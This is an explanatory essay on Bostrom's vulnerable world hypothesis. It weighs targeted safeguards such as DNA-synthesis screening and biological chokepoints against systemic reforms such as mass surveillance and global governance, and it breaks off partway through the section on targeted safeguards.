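# Targeted safeguards or systemic reform against technologies that could devastate civilisation

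## The vulnerable world hypothesis and two ways to respond to it

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at stopping dangerous acts within their borders and at solving the gravest problems between them. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the University of Oxford, named the hypothesis and first stated it precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Looser versions are older. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, trace one to a 1945 speech by Bertrand Russell in the House of Lords, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply in the same journal, the astronomer Milan Ćirković calls Bostrom's paper widely cited.

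Someone who takes the hypothesis seriously could respond in several ways. One is to guard against particular dangers, such as an engineered pathogen, with a separate measure for each. Another is to strengthen states' general capacity for policing and the world's capacity to govern itself, so that society could also withstand dangers nobody has foreseen. A third is to build defensive technology, which makes attacks fail or do less harm without controlling who may act. The conflict is strongest between the first two, and both have a basis in Bostrom's paper.

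### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with good. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology. Most draws so far have been white and none has been black, which he credits to luck rather than careful policy. The definition excludes technologies that destroy only civilisations other than the inventor's. European inventions in seafaring and warfare ruined many indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia, but they were not black balls because those societies had not invented them and humanity as a whole survived.

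His main illustration starts from a real event in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if there had been an easy way to make a bomb, such as passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

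In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard first tries secrecy. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret, but if he says nothing they will make the discovery themselves. He then wins over President Roosevelt (as he did in fact, with Einstein's help), and the United States bans nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The physicists who lose their posts speculate about the reason, and some guess correctly. Somebody talks, and scientists abroad make the discovery anyway. Controlling the materials also fails, because even if a government seized batteries and banned glass-making after a few cities were destroyed, old panes would still be scattered across the landscape. In the optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, under informants, house raids and summary execution for possessing the wrong objects.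 In the pessimistic ending, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

The fictional story is not evidence that any such technology exists, but it shows how much depended on a fact of physics that nobody chose. Controlling materials has worked tolerably well against real nuclear weapons. Nine states have them and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group ever has. The same policy fails in the story only because the ingredients are in every house.

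### What the hypothesis claims

Put loosely, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is a conditional. If technological development continues, civilisation will at some point attain a set of capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That last phrase is his name for the present world order, which he defines by three features:

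1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even an act that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* The world has no reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems between states and protecting global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are involved.
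3. *Diverse motivations.* A large population of people and states has a recognisably human spread of motives. Many of them act largely from self-interest. A few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of a government above states. Bostrom's term also includes a lack of control below them, since murders still happen even though every state forbids them. He treats both kinds of anarchy as matters of degree. How far civilisation would have to move from the default condition to have "sufficiently" left it depends on the danger.

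Bostrom also sets a threshold for devastation, which is an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen per cent is roughly 1.2 billion people today, and more than double the share of humanity that the two world wars and the Spanish flu killed together. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom sets the bar below extinction because he wants to know whether staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. He thinks that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He may be right, but the lower bar also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, and a reader who would accept drastic measures to prevent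 extinction need not accept them to prevent even a very deep and long slump.

The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed. A vulnerability can close again, for instance when an affordable defence appears. The world can also become stable with respect to a vulnerability, in Bostrom's sense, if the default condition changes enough to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. In Gulan Media's interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he said that artificial intelligence and biotechnology are "still at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilisation. He was less sure about information systems, because if social media were nudging public discussion towards some violent state, people might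 not notice until the process was far along.

### Four types of vulnerability

The policies that might help depend on how a black ball would do its damage, and Bostrom distinguishes four ways.

In a **Type-1** vulnerability, such as "easy nukes", destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring it about. The more damage a single attack can do, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one bulky atomic bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The residual exists because any randomly selected person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether from ideological hatred, revenge, delusion,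 a plan of extortion or curiosity, so a large enough population will contain some who do. How many there are is an empirical question that the definition doesn't settle.

Halving the residual would probably reduce the danger by much less than half. If devastation requires at least *n* willing attackers and R people are willing, halving R saves civilisation only if *n* lies between R/2 and R. Nobody knows *n* even roughly, so we can treat each order of magnitude as equally likely. If *n* could fall anywhere in the *k* orders of magnitude below R, the chance that it lies in that interval is log₁₀(2)/*k*, or about 0.3/*k*. That is 10 per cent for three orders of magnitude and 5 per cent for six. Bostrom gives the same figures for the reduction in risk. He allows one exception. If a new technology at first needs special equipment and expertise, so that only the staff of certain laboratories can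 use it, screening those staff more closely could significantly reduce the risk.

In a **Type-2a** vulnerability, powerful actors with ordinary motives, usually states, have the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them. By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and strike back, many of them on submarines, which removed much of the reason to strike first. In the "safe first strike" scenario, submarines are instead easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side attacks first utterly destroys the other and escapes largely unharmed, so mutual fear could start a war even if neither side wanted one.

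**Type-2b** covers individually tiny harms that add up to devastation. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive than it really is, so emissions that would have warmed the planet by about 3°C warm it by 15 or 20°C, though no single driver or power station does appreciable damage. Bostrom also imagines a private action that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He guesses that an X of less than 1 per cent might be enough to persuade half the population to take it.

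The remaining type, **Type-0**, is a hidden accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, correctly calculated that it would not. But in 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. It was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not the earlier one. Igniting the atmosphere would not have been a clean case of Type-0, however, because the project might have gone ahead despite a known risk, out of fear of a German bomb, which would have been a failure of coordination. Bostrom's cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle-physics experiment unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic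 form of matter. Even a well-coordinated world would have chosen to run that experiment.

### Targeted safeguards and systemic reform

The wording of the hypothesis suggests four possible solutions: restrict technological development, change people's motives, strengthen preventive policing or strengthen global governance. Bostrom thinks that a complete halt to invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, and that changing motives could give only very partial protection. He concludes that only policing and governance together offer a general solution. The case for systemic reform rests mostly on this conclusion.

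In his closing pages, Bostrom recommends something much more modest. He suggests that anyone trying to protect civilisation might do well to begin with "partial solutions and low-hanging fruits" in the fields where black balls seem most likely to appear. His examples come mostly from biotechnology. Governments could track key materials and equipment, require suppliers to know their customers, run background checks on staff in certain laboratories and make it easier for whistleblowers to come forward. But he warns that the protection from such measures "covers only special subsets of scenarios, and might be temporary", and that fundamental changes in policing and governance may be the only way to get a general ability to cope. Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), repeat both the advice and the warning for a wider public. They add licensing requirements for do-it-yourself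 genetic engineering, and more money and verification powers for the Biological Weapons Convention.

Supporters of targeted safeguards and supporters of systemic reform can therefore both cite the same page in their favour. It does not settle how to divide effort between the two approaches, or when to move from one to the other.

Beckstead (2013), in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, had already drawn a similar distinction between work on specific pivotal challenges and work that improves humanity's ability to handle a broad range of them. For dangerous technology, a *targeted safeguard* is a measure against one named danger or one route to it. A *systemic reform* is a lasting increase in the general capacity for preventive policing or global governance, useful against dangers that nobody has yet identified.

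The most basic difference between the two responses is scope. A targeted safeguard requires somebody to have recognised the danger, and in the plain version of the urn nobody can, because the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. Bostrom finds this version too simple and suggests imagining balls with different textures that give some clue to their colour before anyone pulls them out. Targeted safeguards can do more when those clues are better.

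Targeted safeguards can also be quicker to put in place than systemic reform. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States gave more weight to controlling access to dangerous pathogens. Institutions that handle them must now assess the suitability of staff with access, and federal agencies also vet those staff. Bostrom expects a full system of surveillance and response to take many years to build, not counting the time needed to win political support, and he notes that a few unwilling states can delay an international agreement for decades. But targeted efforts can be slow too. Nuclear weapons are a clearly identified danger, yet decades of effort have produced only limited disarmament.

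The political difficulty of a measure depends largely on who has to give something up. Background checks burden the staff of some laboratories, and customer checks burden their suppliers. Systemic reform would require whole populations to give up privacy and states to give up some sovereignty, possibly to prevent a danger that no one can yet identify. Bostrom admits that without incontrovertible evidence the will to act "may never materialize".

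A legislature that regrets a licensing rule can repeal it, but systemic reforms may be harder to reverse. Bostrom quotes a warning that an architecture of surveillance, once in place, "would be difficult to dismantle", and adds that a world government controlled by the wrong people might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Easy repeal also has a drawback, because a later government can let a useful safeguard lapse.

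Bostrom mentions measures of both kinds for all four types of vulnerability, though he does not set them side by side:

| Vulnerability | Targeted safeguard | Systemic reform |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1: destruction becomes easy | DNA synthesis as a service from a few closely monitored providers | Policing that can intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction |
| Type-2a: powerful actors gain incentives to destroy | A ban on nuclear weapons with intrusive inspections | Global governance that can suppress arms races in any weapon of mass destruction |
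| Type-2b: many small harms add up | The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Global governance that can make every state do its part in any such problem |
| Type-0: hidden accident | Calculations, before the first nuclear test, of whether the atmosphere would ignite | Global governance that can regulate the use of any potential black-ball technology |

Reform helps least in the last row, the Type-0 case. By definition, the actors there would go ahead even if they were fully coordinated, so a world authority relying on the same faulty calculations would also approve the fatal experiment. Reform could still help in a narrower way, by restraining reckless imitators after a careful first developer had stopped.

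The nuclear ban is both targeted and systemic. It concerns a single kind of weapon, but Bostrom offers it as an example of what strong global governance could achieve, because inspectors would need whatever access it took to guarantee that nobody rebuilt an arsenal. Worldwide licensing of DNA synthesis machines would be a similar hybrid. It would cover one technology, but every state would have to take part, because attackers could otherwise go to the country with the laxest rules. Somebody would also have to inspect every state and deal with any that refused. An inspectorate with those powers could later take on a second technology with much less effort than the first required.

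EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes the number of causal paths through which a measure works from the number of steps in each path. Handing out bed nets against malaria works by one short path, while promoting peace works by many long ones. Worldwide licensing would work by a single path, as a targeted safeguard does, but the path would be long because nearly every government would have to agree to it and carry it out competently.

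Systemic reforms can also be scaled down until they resemble targeted safeguards. Bostrom describes a system in which everybody wears a device that films and records them, and, in a note, a partial version for people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". An even milder measure would only bar people under weak suspicion from the relevant equipment and materials, which is little more than a background check. Bostrom and van der Merwe count a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon or a highly robust system of cooperation between states as effective global governance, and they take no position on which is best. Cooperation between states could develop from treaties on single technologies, but it would amount to systemic reform only if states kept to the treaties even against their vital interests and could extend them to a danger that had just appeared.

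## The case for systemic reform

Bostrom recommends starting with narrow measures, but his main argument is about what could protect civilisation from any technology that could devastate it, including those nobody has thought of. He rules out the alternatives one at a time, leaving only preventive policing and global governance. He adds that work on both may have to begin before anyone can see the danger.

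### The argument by elimination

He doesn't number his steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, devastation becomes extremely likely as long as technological development continues and the semi-anarchic default condition persists.
2. To avoid devastation, people must therefore stop technological development or change at least one of the three features of the default condition, namely diverse motives, weak preventive policing and weak global governance.
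3. A general halt to technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe.
4. Changing people's motives would leave most of the danger in place.
5. Secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and caution each fail against at least one type of vulnerability.
6. Preventive policing can stop dangerous individuals but not dangerous states. Global governance can restrain states, but it cannot stop individuals unless somebody polices them.
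7. A general ability to survive black balls therefore requires both.

The argument depends mainly on steps 3 to 5. Bostrom uses "technology" so broadly that it includes scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies, so giving it up would mean ending almost all invention everywhere. Selective restraint is more realistic. Researchers could, for example, avoid laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that might make weapons material easier to produce. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly justify that risk. Even a month's delay could help if a dangerous technology adds to the risk every month until a defence is ready. But delay would not solve a vulnerability in which destruction stays easier than protection however far technology advances. Nor would it help with Type-0 vulnerabilities, where the danger is a hidden accident, because nobody knows which technology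 to avoid.

Changing motives works worst against Type-1, where destruction becomes easy. Some Type-1 technologies would need only one willing attacker anywhere in the world, so reformers would have to eliminate the apocalyptic residual entirely. Changing motives is more promising for Type-2a, where the dangerous actors are a few powerful states. "Safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In the Type-2b example, civilisation is ruined if half the population takes a privately profitable action. A moral campaign that doubled the temptation people could resist, from 1 per cent of income to 2 per cent, would save civilisation only if the gain from that action fell between those two figures. However, Bostrom allows that slightly kinder people might also support stronger institutions, which could matter more than their private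 restraint.

Secrecy also fails against type-1 vulnerabilities, since other scientists can rediscover whatever one group hides. Even without rediscovery, a secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of publishing, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 300 people each have a 1 per cent probability of publishing, the chance of a leak is 95 per cent. Some of them may publish on principle. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, because the article's author believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment. Attempts at restraint can also draw attention to the information, as happened when scientists argued openly about whether to publish results on bird flu. Bostrom recognises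 that these cases may give too gloomy a picture, because a successful suppression might leave no public record.

Controlling materials does not work against a Type-1 technology whose ingredients are already everywhere. This may be becoming true of biology, where existing rules focus on samples of dangerous organisms while security specialists worry increasingly about information and tools. Deterrence also fails against Type-1 technologies, because members of the apocalyptic residual will act even if they are certain to be caught. Between states, deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate, which a "safe first strike" removes.

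Caution helps most against Type-0, and only if less careful people don't soon get the same technology. It doesn't stop a Type-1 attacker, who wants to cause harm, or help with Type-2b, where one person's restraint makes no noticeable difference. In Type-2a, a cautious state may lose to a reckless one. Risk assessment lowers the risk only if it leads somebody to take another measure, and it can raise the risk by drawing attention to a dangerous idea.

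Even in combination, the narrower measures are not a *general* solution, because Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario would defeat all of them at once. In that scenario, the idea is easy to rediscover, the ingredients are in every house, the attackers don't fear punishment, and other people's caution makes no difference.

But policing and governance don't meet that standard either. Bostrom claims only that together they would stabilise "most vulnerabilities", and hidden accidents would largely escape them. Eliminating the alternatives shows that policing and governance cover cases the narrower measures miss, but not how common those cases are, and the argument's practical importance depends on that. His list of countermeasures also has no separate entry for defensive technology. He favours speeding it up, but does not expect it to work where destruction has a lasting advantage.

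### Why some cases need both

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction. In a population of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city in a case like "easy nukes". Punishing them afterwards would be useless, so he argues that the state must watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. He therefore makes preventive policing the answer to Type-1 vulnerabilities.

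How well surveillance would work depends on how long preparations for an attack take, whether they are observable, and whether they look different from activities society wants to allow. Bostrom thinks a state making full use of existing technology could stabilise a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities. He gives no figures, and whether surveillance could be that reliable is a separate question.

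In Type-2a scenarios the state is the danger, so better control of its citizens doesn't help. Better control might even do harm, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that could effectively tax, conscript and persuade their populations. More surveillance could make arms treaties easier to verify, but Bostrom thinks it just as plausible that the overall effect would be bad unless states also had a reliable way to settle their disputes.

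Global governance addresses the incentive to attack. In the "safe first strike" scenario, a body with enough power could forbid the attack and order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, or it could keep an arsenal to use against any state that tried to rebuild one. Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once effective global governance exists. He uses the term to mean a reliable ability to solve such problems, so his claim is nearly true by definition, and the difficulty lies in creating a body with that ability.

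Type-2b vulnerabilities usually need governance more than surveillance. Greenhouse gases take time to accumulate, so a government can penalise polluters after the fact, and it doesn't matter if a few escape punishment. The difficulty is getting every government to take part. Bostrom imagines one exception, a "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join it and so keeps growing. Authorities might need surveillance to break up such a mob before it became too strong.

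Bostrom's clearest example of a case that needs both is a pathogen so powerful that a single release could kill billions. It is a Type-1 danger, so every state has to police its own population almost perfectly. One state might refuse, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a state, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that the danger to its neighbours is far greater.

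Voluntary agreement would be a weak basis for such a system. If 195 states each had an independent 99 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them complied would be only about 14 per cent. Somebody would therefore need the power to compel states that refused, including democracies whose citizens had knowingly chosen privacy. This is the paper's most demanding conclusion, and it follows fairly directly from the assumption that a single failure anywhere would be intolerable.

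Bostrom concedes in a note that the two remedies, global coordination and effective national policing, might each make the other less likely. Leaders with strong surveillance powers might also become more prone to foolish decisions, which would increase the risk of a hidden accident.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. The original Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which an unseen guard could watch any inmate. In the modern version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software identifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects in real time.

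If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" looks and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. A person who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which would include most buildings and vehicles.

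Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers that a government could put the system to other uses. He also gives it some protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until investigators need to see them, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variation, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised clip, and the authorities receive the full feed only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. But the coverage is nearly total. The authorities wouldn't even need to break encryption, because the cameras would capture whatever people typed or read on their screens.

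He suggests that monitoring the whole world may soon be affordable. If the annual cost fell to about $140 a person, the total for eight billion people would be roughly $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He argues that the system might even save money overall, because there would be much less crime and so less need for police, courts and prisons. The $140 figure is an illustration of what the price might become, and the saving depends on the system working as intended.

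Bostrom sees two ways a society might come to accept such a system. It could drift there, as companies collect more data for advertising and governments use monitoring against crimes that outrage the public, until only a small further step is left. Or a disaster could force the change. After the loss of several cities, he expects people would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, and a tag around the neck might look moderate by comparison.

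### Why reform might have to come first

Bostrom argues that if governments wait for a black ball to come into view before introducing universal surveillance and strong global governance, the lead time may be too short. Lead time is the interval between a danger becoming visible and the moment when protection must be working. If governments could introduce these measures on demand, even someone who accepts the case for them would have reason to wait, because both have obvious dangers.

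He imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a paper in *Science*. A week later, a blogger in search of readers explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have only hours or days to impose intense social control, but a system like the Panopticon would take many years to build.

International agreement has its own delays. Diplomats have to justify the arrangement, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The lead time could even be negative if protection had to be in place before everyone accepted that the danger was real, either because the evidence left room for denial or because governments couldn't explain the threat without spreading it.

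If a system takes ten years to build and a danger can be seen only three days ahead, work has to begin almost ten years before the danger appears. The case of nuclear weapons suggests that states may not agree quickly even when a danger is visible, though a threat graver than nuclear war might lead them to agree sooner. Bostrom grants this possibility but thinks it too uncertain to stake civilisation on. He would rather use periods of relative peace to build better ways of settling international disputes. He also observes that states' ability to monitor their own citizens is growing much faster than any capacity for global governance. By his reasoning, then, work on global governance most needs an early start.

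The blogger is an extreme case, however. If a black ball at first needed a specialised laboratory, closer screening of staff might give governments several years to prepare something more lasting. Bostrom doesn't estimate how often the lead time would be days and how often years, so the timing argument gives a reason not to rely on waiting but doesn't show how large the risk of waiting is. It also poses a problem for reformers, because a system that takes ten years to build is no use against a black ball that arrives next year.

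### Building the system and leaving it on standby

One response to the timing problem is to build the means of surveillance and interception in advance but not use them fully until an emergency. Bostrom thinks this could be enough for Type-1 vulnerabilities. A civilisation capable of extremely effective policing would no longer have one of the features that define the default condition, even if it did not fully use that capacity.

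A standby system would still be very intrusive to build, because if governments had to switch it on within hours, the cameras would already have to be in people's homes or around their necks. Somebody would also have to notice the danger in time to switch it on. And a dormant system would lose much of the reduction in everyday crime on which Bostrom bases his claim that the Panopticon might pay for itself.

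Bostrom accepts that the capacity for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it. One way to reduce the risk is what he calls structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with the rest removed or anonymised. He sees no fundamental technical barrier to a system that is both effective and somewhat resistant to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. Even a system that worked perfectly might inspire others to build versions without its democratic safeguards.

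His most interesting defence of the idea is that a careful project begun in calm conditions could *reduce* the risk of totalitarianism if it replaced a worse one that frightened governments would have rushed through in a crisis. This holds only if such a crisis is likely enough and the project stays careful. If no crisis would have come, the project has only added a danger. Bostrom thinks even some net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for general protection against Type-1 threats.

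### How far the conclusion reaches

Bostrom describes the result as a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. He discusses the difficulties only briefly and the drawbacks hardly at all because, he says, people already know them well, and he warns readers not to infer that they are minor. He also mentions benefits, such as fewer wars, more trade and milder criminal penalties, but doesn't try to weigh all the considerations together.

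He says that the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who puts that probability at 10 per cent should therefore give the reason about a fifth as much weight as someone who puts it at 50 per cent. Let *p* be the probability of the hypothesis, *s* the share of the resulting danger that reform would remove beyond what narrower measures could, *D* the badness of devastation and *C* the harm and expense of reform, including the risk of tyranny. If we ignore its other benefits, reform is worthwhile only if *p* × *s* × *D* is greater than *C*. A large *D* can make up for a small *p*, so the argument has some force even for people who doubt the hypothesis. But *s* could also be small, and society bears most of *C* even if the hypothesis is false.

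The argument also supports only certain powers. Domestically, it supports an extremely reliable capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as mass murder. It gives no reason to suppress unpopular opinions or unusual ways of living, although a government could use the same cameras for that. Internationally, it supports institutions that can prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, control potential black-ball technologies and manage the worst commons problems. States could still disagree about nearly everything else.

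This narrowness is less reassuring than it may sound, because the argument sets no conditions on who holds the power. Bostrom says that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would in theory suffice. Legitimacy may be desirable for other reasons, but a reader who wants accountable global governance would need to argue for the accountability separately.

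### Preparing for threats that nobody can predict

A second argument for general capacities doesn't depend on black balls. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) distinguishes targeted efforts, such as preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth, from broad efforts, such as improving education for talented young people. Broad efforts rely on benefits that spread in ways nobody can foresee. He treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in the middle.

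Advocates of systemic reform argue that broad improvements are more robust when people cannot predict the threat. The EA Forum entry on the subject quotes an example in which someone in the year 1500 reads a novel that features a telephone and wants future generations to communicate over long distances as well as possible. Drafting telephone designs would be pointless, since the reader knows almost nothing about how telephones might work. Becoming a teacher, or defending science against political and religious threats, would do more good, because future generations could then invent the telephone themselves.

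Brian Tomasik and Gwern Branwen use similar cases in the same entry. Tomasik argues that an altruist in 1800 would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific issue for later centuries, but could have guessed that world peace and wiser institutions would matter. Branwen imagines an Englishman of 1500 who tries to prevent the end of the world by studying the Devil, when he could have contributed to the economic and scientific growth that eventually produced vaccines.

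These examples are persuasive about guesses made centuries ahead but weaker for the next few decades, and Tomasik confines his doubts about present-day guesses to issues more than a few decades away. In a reply that the EA Forum entry also reports, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the past is a misleading guide because most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. People can name those technologies and work on them directly. He adds that extra effort should go to narrow work because broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding. That is a strong reason not to put more money into broad work in general, but it is not evidence that global governance is well funded.

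Beckstead mentions surveillance in a different context. He reasons that if humanity is to have a very long future, it must at some point make the risk of destruction in any century extremely small. He suggests that very effective surveillance technology or political institutions might achieve this. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a century, the chance of surviving a thousand centuries is about 1 in 23,000. A civilisation that keeps adding safeguards but always leaves some danger will therefore probably be destroyed eventually, unless the remaining danger keeps shrinking. This strengthens the case for systemic reform over the very long run, but Beckstead offers surveillance only as one possible route to safety and doesn't compare it with the alternatives.

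The argument from robustness supports surveillance much less strongly than it supports education or peace. Surveillance protects people in essentially one way, by catching an individual who is preparing an attack, although the same cameras could reveal preparations with many different technologies. Education and peace can help in many ways at once, including ways nobody has thought of.

Broad measures are also attractive because they usually do some good even if the forecast behind them is wrong. The teacher in 1500 would have been useful even if nobody had invented the telephone. A surveillance system built to guard against a black ball that never comes might reduce crime, but it would also remain as a tool of oppression. Beckstead gives particular weight to changes that last because later generations find them hard to reverse, and he stresses that such changes can be for the worse. By his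 reasoning, the permanence of a surveillance system could be a strong reason against building it.

The two arguments also conflict over science. Beckstead counts better science among the broad improvements, and he tentatively calculates that faster development could make humanity safer. He assumes a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers in the next century, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that this causes extinction. If humanity got through the dangerous century in 99 years, it would avoid 1 per cent of that risk, or one part in 100 million. He also assumes that the future has an expected length of ten billion years, so the gain is 100 expected years of civilisation. He admits that another calculation might give the opposite sign. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, faster science could well be harmful, because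 people would invent new technologies more quickly without necessarily improving their institutions at the same rate.

A reliable way for great powers to settle their disputes is therefore the reform that best fits the argument from robustness. It would be valuable for many reasons even if no technology could devastate civilisation, and it would not require people to wear surveillance cameras.

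## The case for targeted safeguards

Supporters of targeted safeguards think most of the protection civilisation needs could come from measures like requiring companies to screen their orders for synthetic DNA. A government can require this without watching its whole population or waiting for a rival power's consent. In the supporters' view, the worst dangers are concentrated in a few fields that people can already name, and attackers in those fields have to pass through a small number of chokepoints. Governments could adopt narrow rules there within months or a few years, and repeal any that turn out to be mistakes. Supporters can hold this view and still accept the vulnerable world hypothesis, and some are at least as worried about biology as Bostrom is.

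### A few fields and their chokepoints

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that biology is by far the area that worries him most, because an attack could kill millions and is hard to defend against. Cyberattacks worry him less because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have some hope of keeping up.

Amodei reasons that somebody who could release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a promising career and a lot to lose, and such people very rarely want to commit mass murder. The "disturbed loner" who does want to usually lacks the skill. An AI system that coached him through every step would remove that protection, so Amodei wants to stop AI systems from doing this. How close the danger is remains disputed. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes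 the evidence behind such warnings as limited, and successful biological attacks as exceedingly rare.

A chokepoint is a step that every route to an attack must pass through, and that few enough people control for rules to work there. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argued that an attacker using biology needs both synthetic DNA and the knowledge of which viruses would cause a pandemic, and he identified these as two chokepoints. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already had the skills to assemble a virus from synthetic DNA. They could not reliably start a new pandemic, because nobody had yet shown which viruses would cause one. Esvelt would restrict both the knowledge and the DNA until the world can reliably detect and contain an outbreak. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that AI already helps moderately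 skilled people to alter existing viruses, but that they still can't make one without access to the biology supply chain.

Esvelt proposes restricting the knowledge through a pandemic test-ban treaty, modelled on the ban on nuclear tests. It would forbid the small group of experiments that can show credibly that a virus could cause a pandemic. Such results are easy to fake, so few people would believe a rogue state or terrorist group that announced one. The treaty would therefore help mainly by stopping reputable scientists who would otherwise publish in good faith. It would require far less than the near-perfect compliance that Bostrom needs from every state, but it would not stop a capable group that did the experiments for its own use.

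Esvelt also argues that the world would lose little by not doing the experiments. He reports that at any given time there are more than a hundred pandemic-capable viruses for every severe natural pandemic in a typical century. Any particular virus therefore has less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a natural pandemic within a century. If scientists publicly identify one, and the chance that somebody deliberately releases it is then 1 per cent a year, the expected number of releases over a century is one. Publication would then kill about a hundred people for every person it saved, even if it let health authorities completely prevent the natural outbreak.

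The annual figure of 1 per cent is a guess. Esvelt bases it on a few historical cases, such as that of Seiichi Endo, a trained virologist who started a biological weapons programme for the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. But even if the true risk were fifty times lower, publication would still cause more deaths than it prevented.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal also favours modest measures, though its two authors are much less alarmed. They have spent much of their careers separating environmentalists' predictions of apocalypse from the real risks of climate change and nuclear power, and they claim no special knowledge of AI. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones, and the necessary interventions are "much closer at hand and less sweeping or novel" than the people predicting catastrophe or their critics suggest. They think the debate about AI has focused too much on machines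 with goals of their own and too little on what people might do with the machines.

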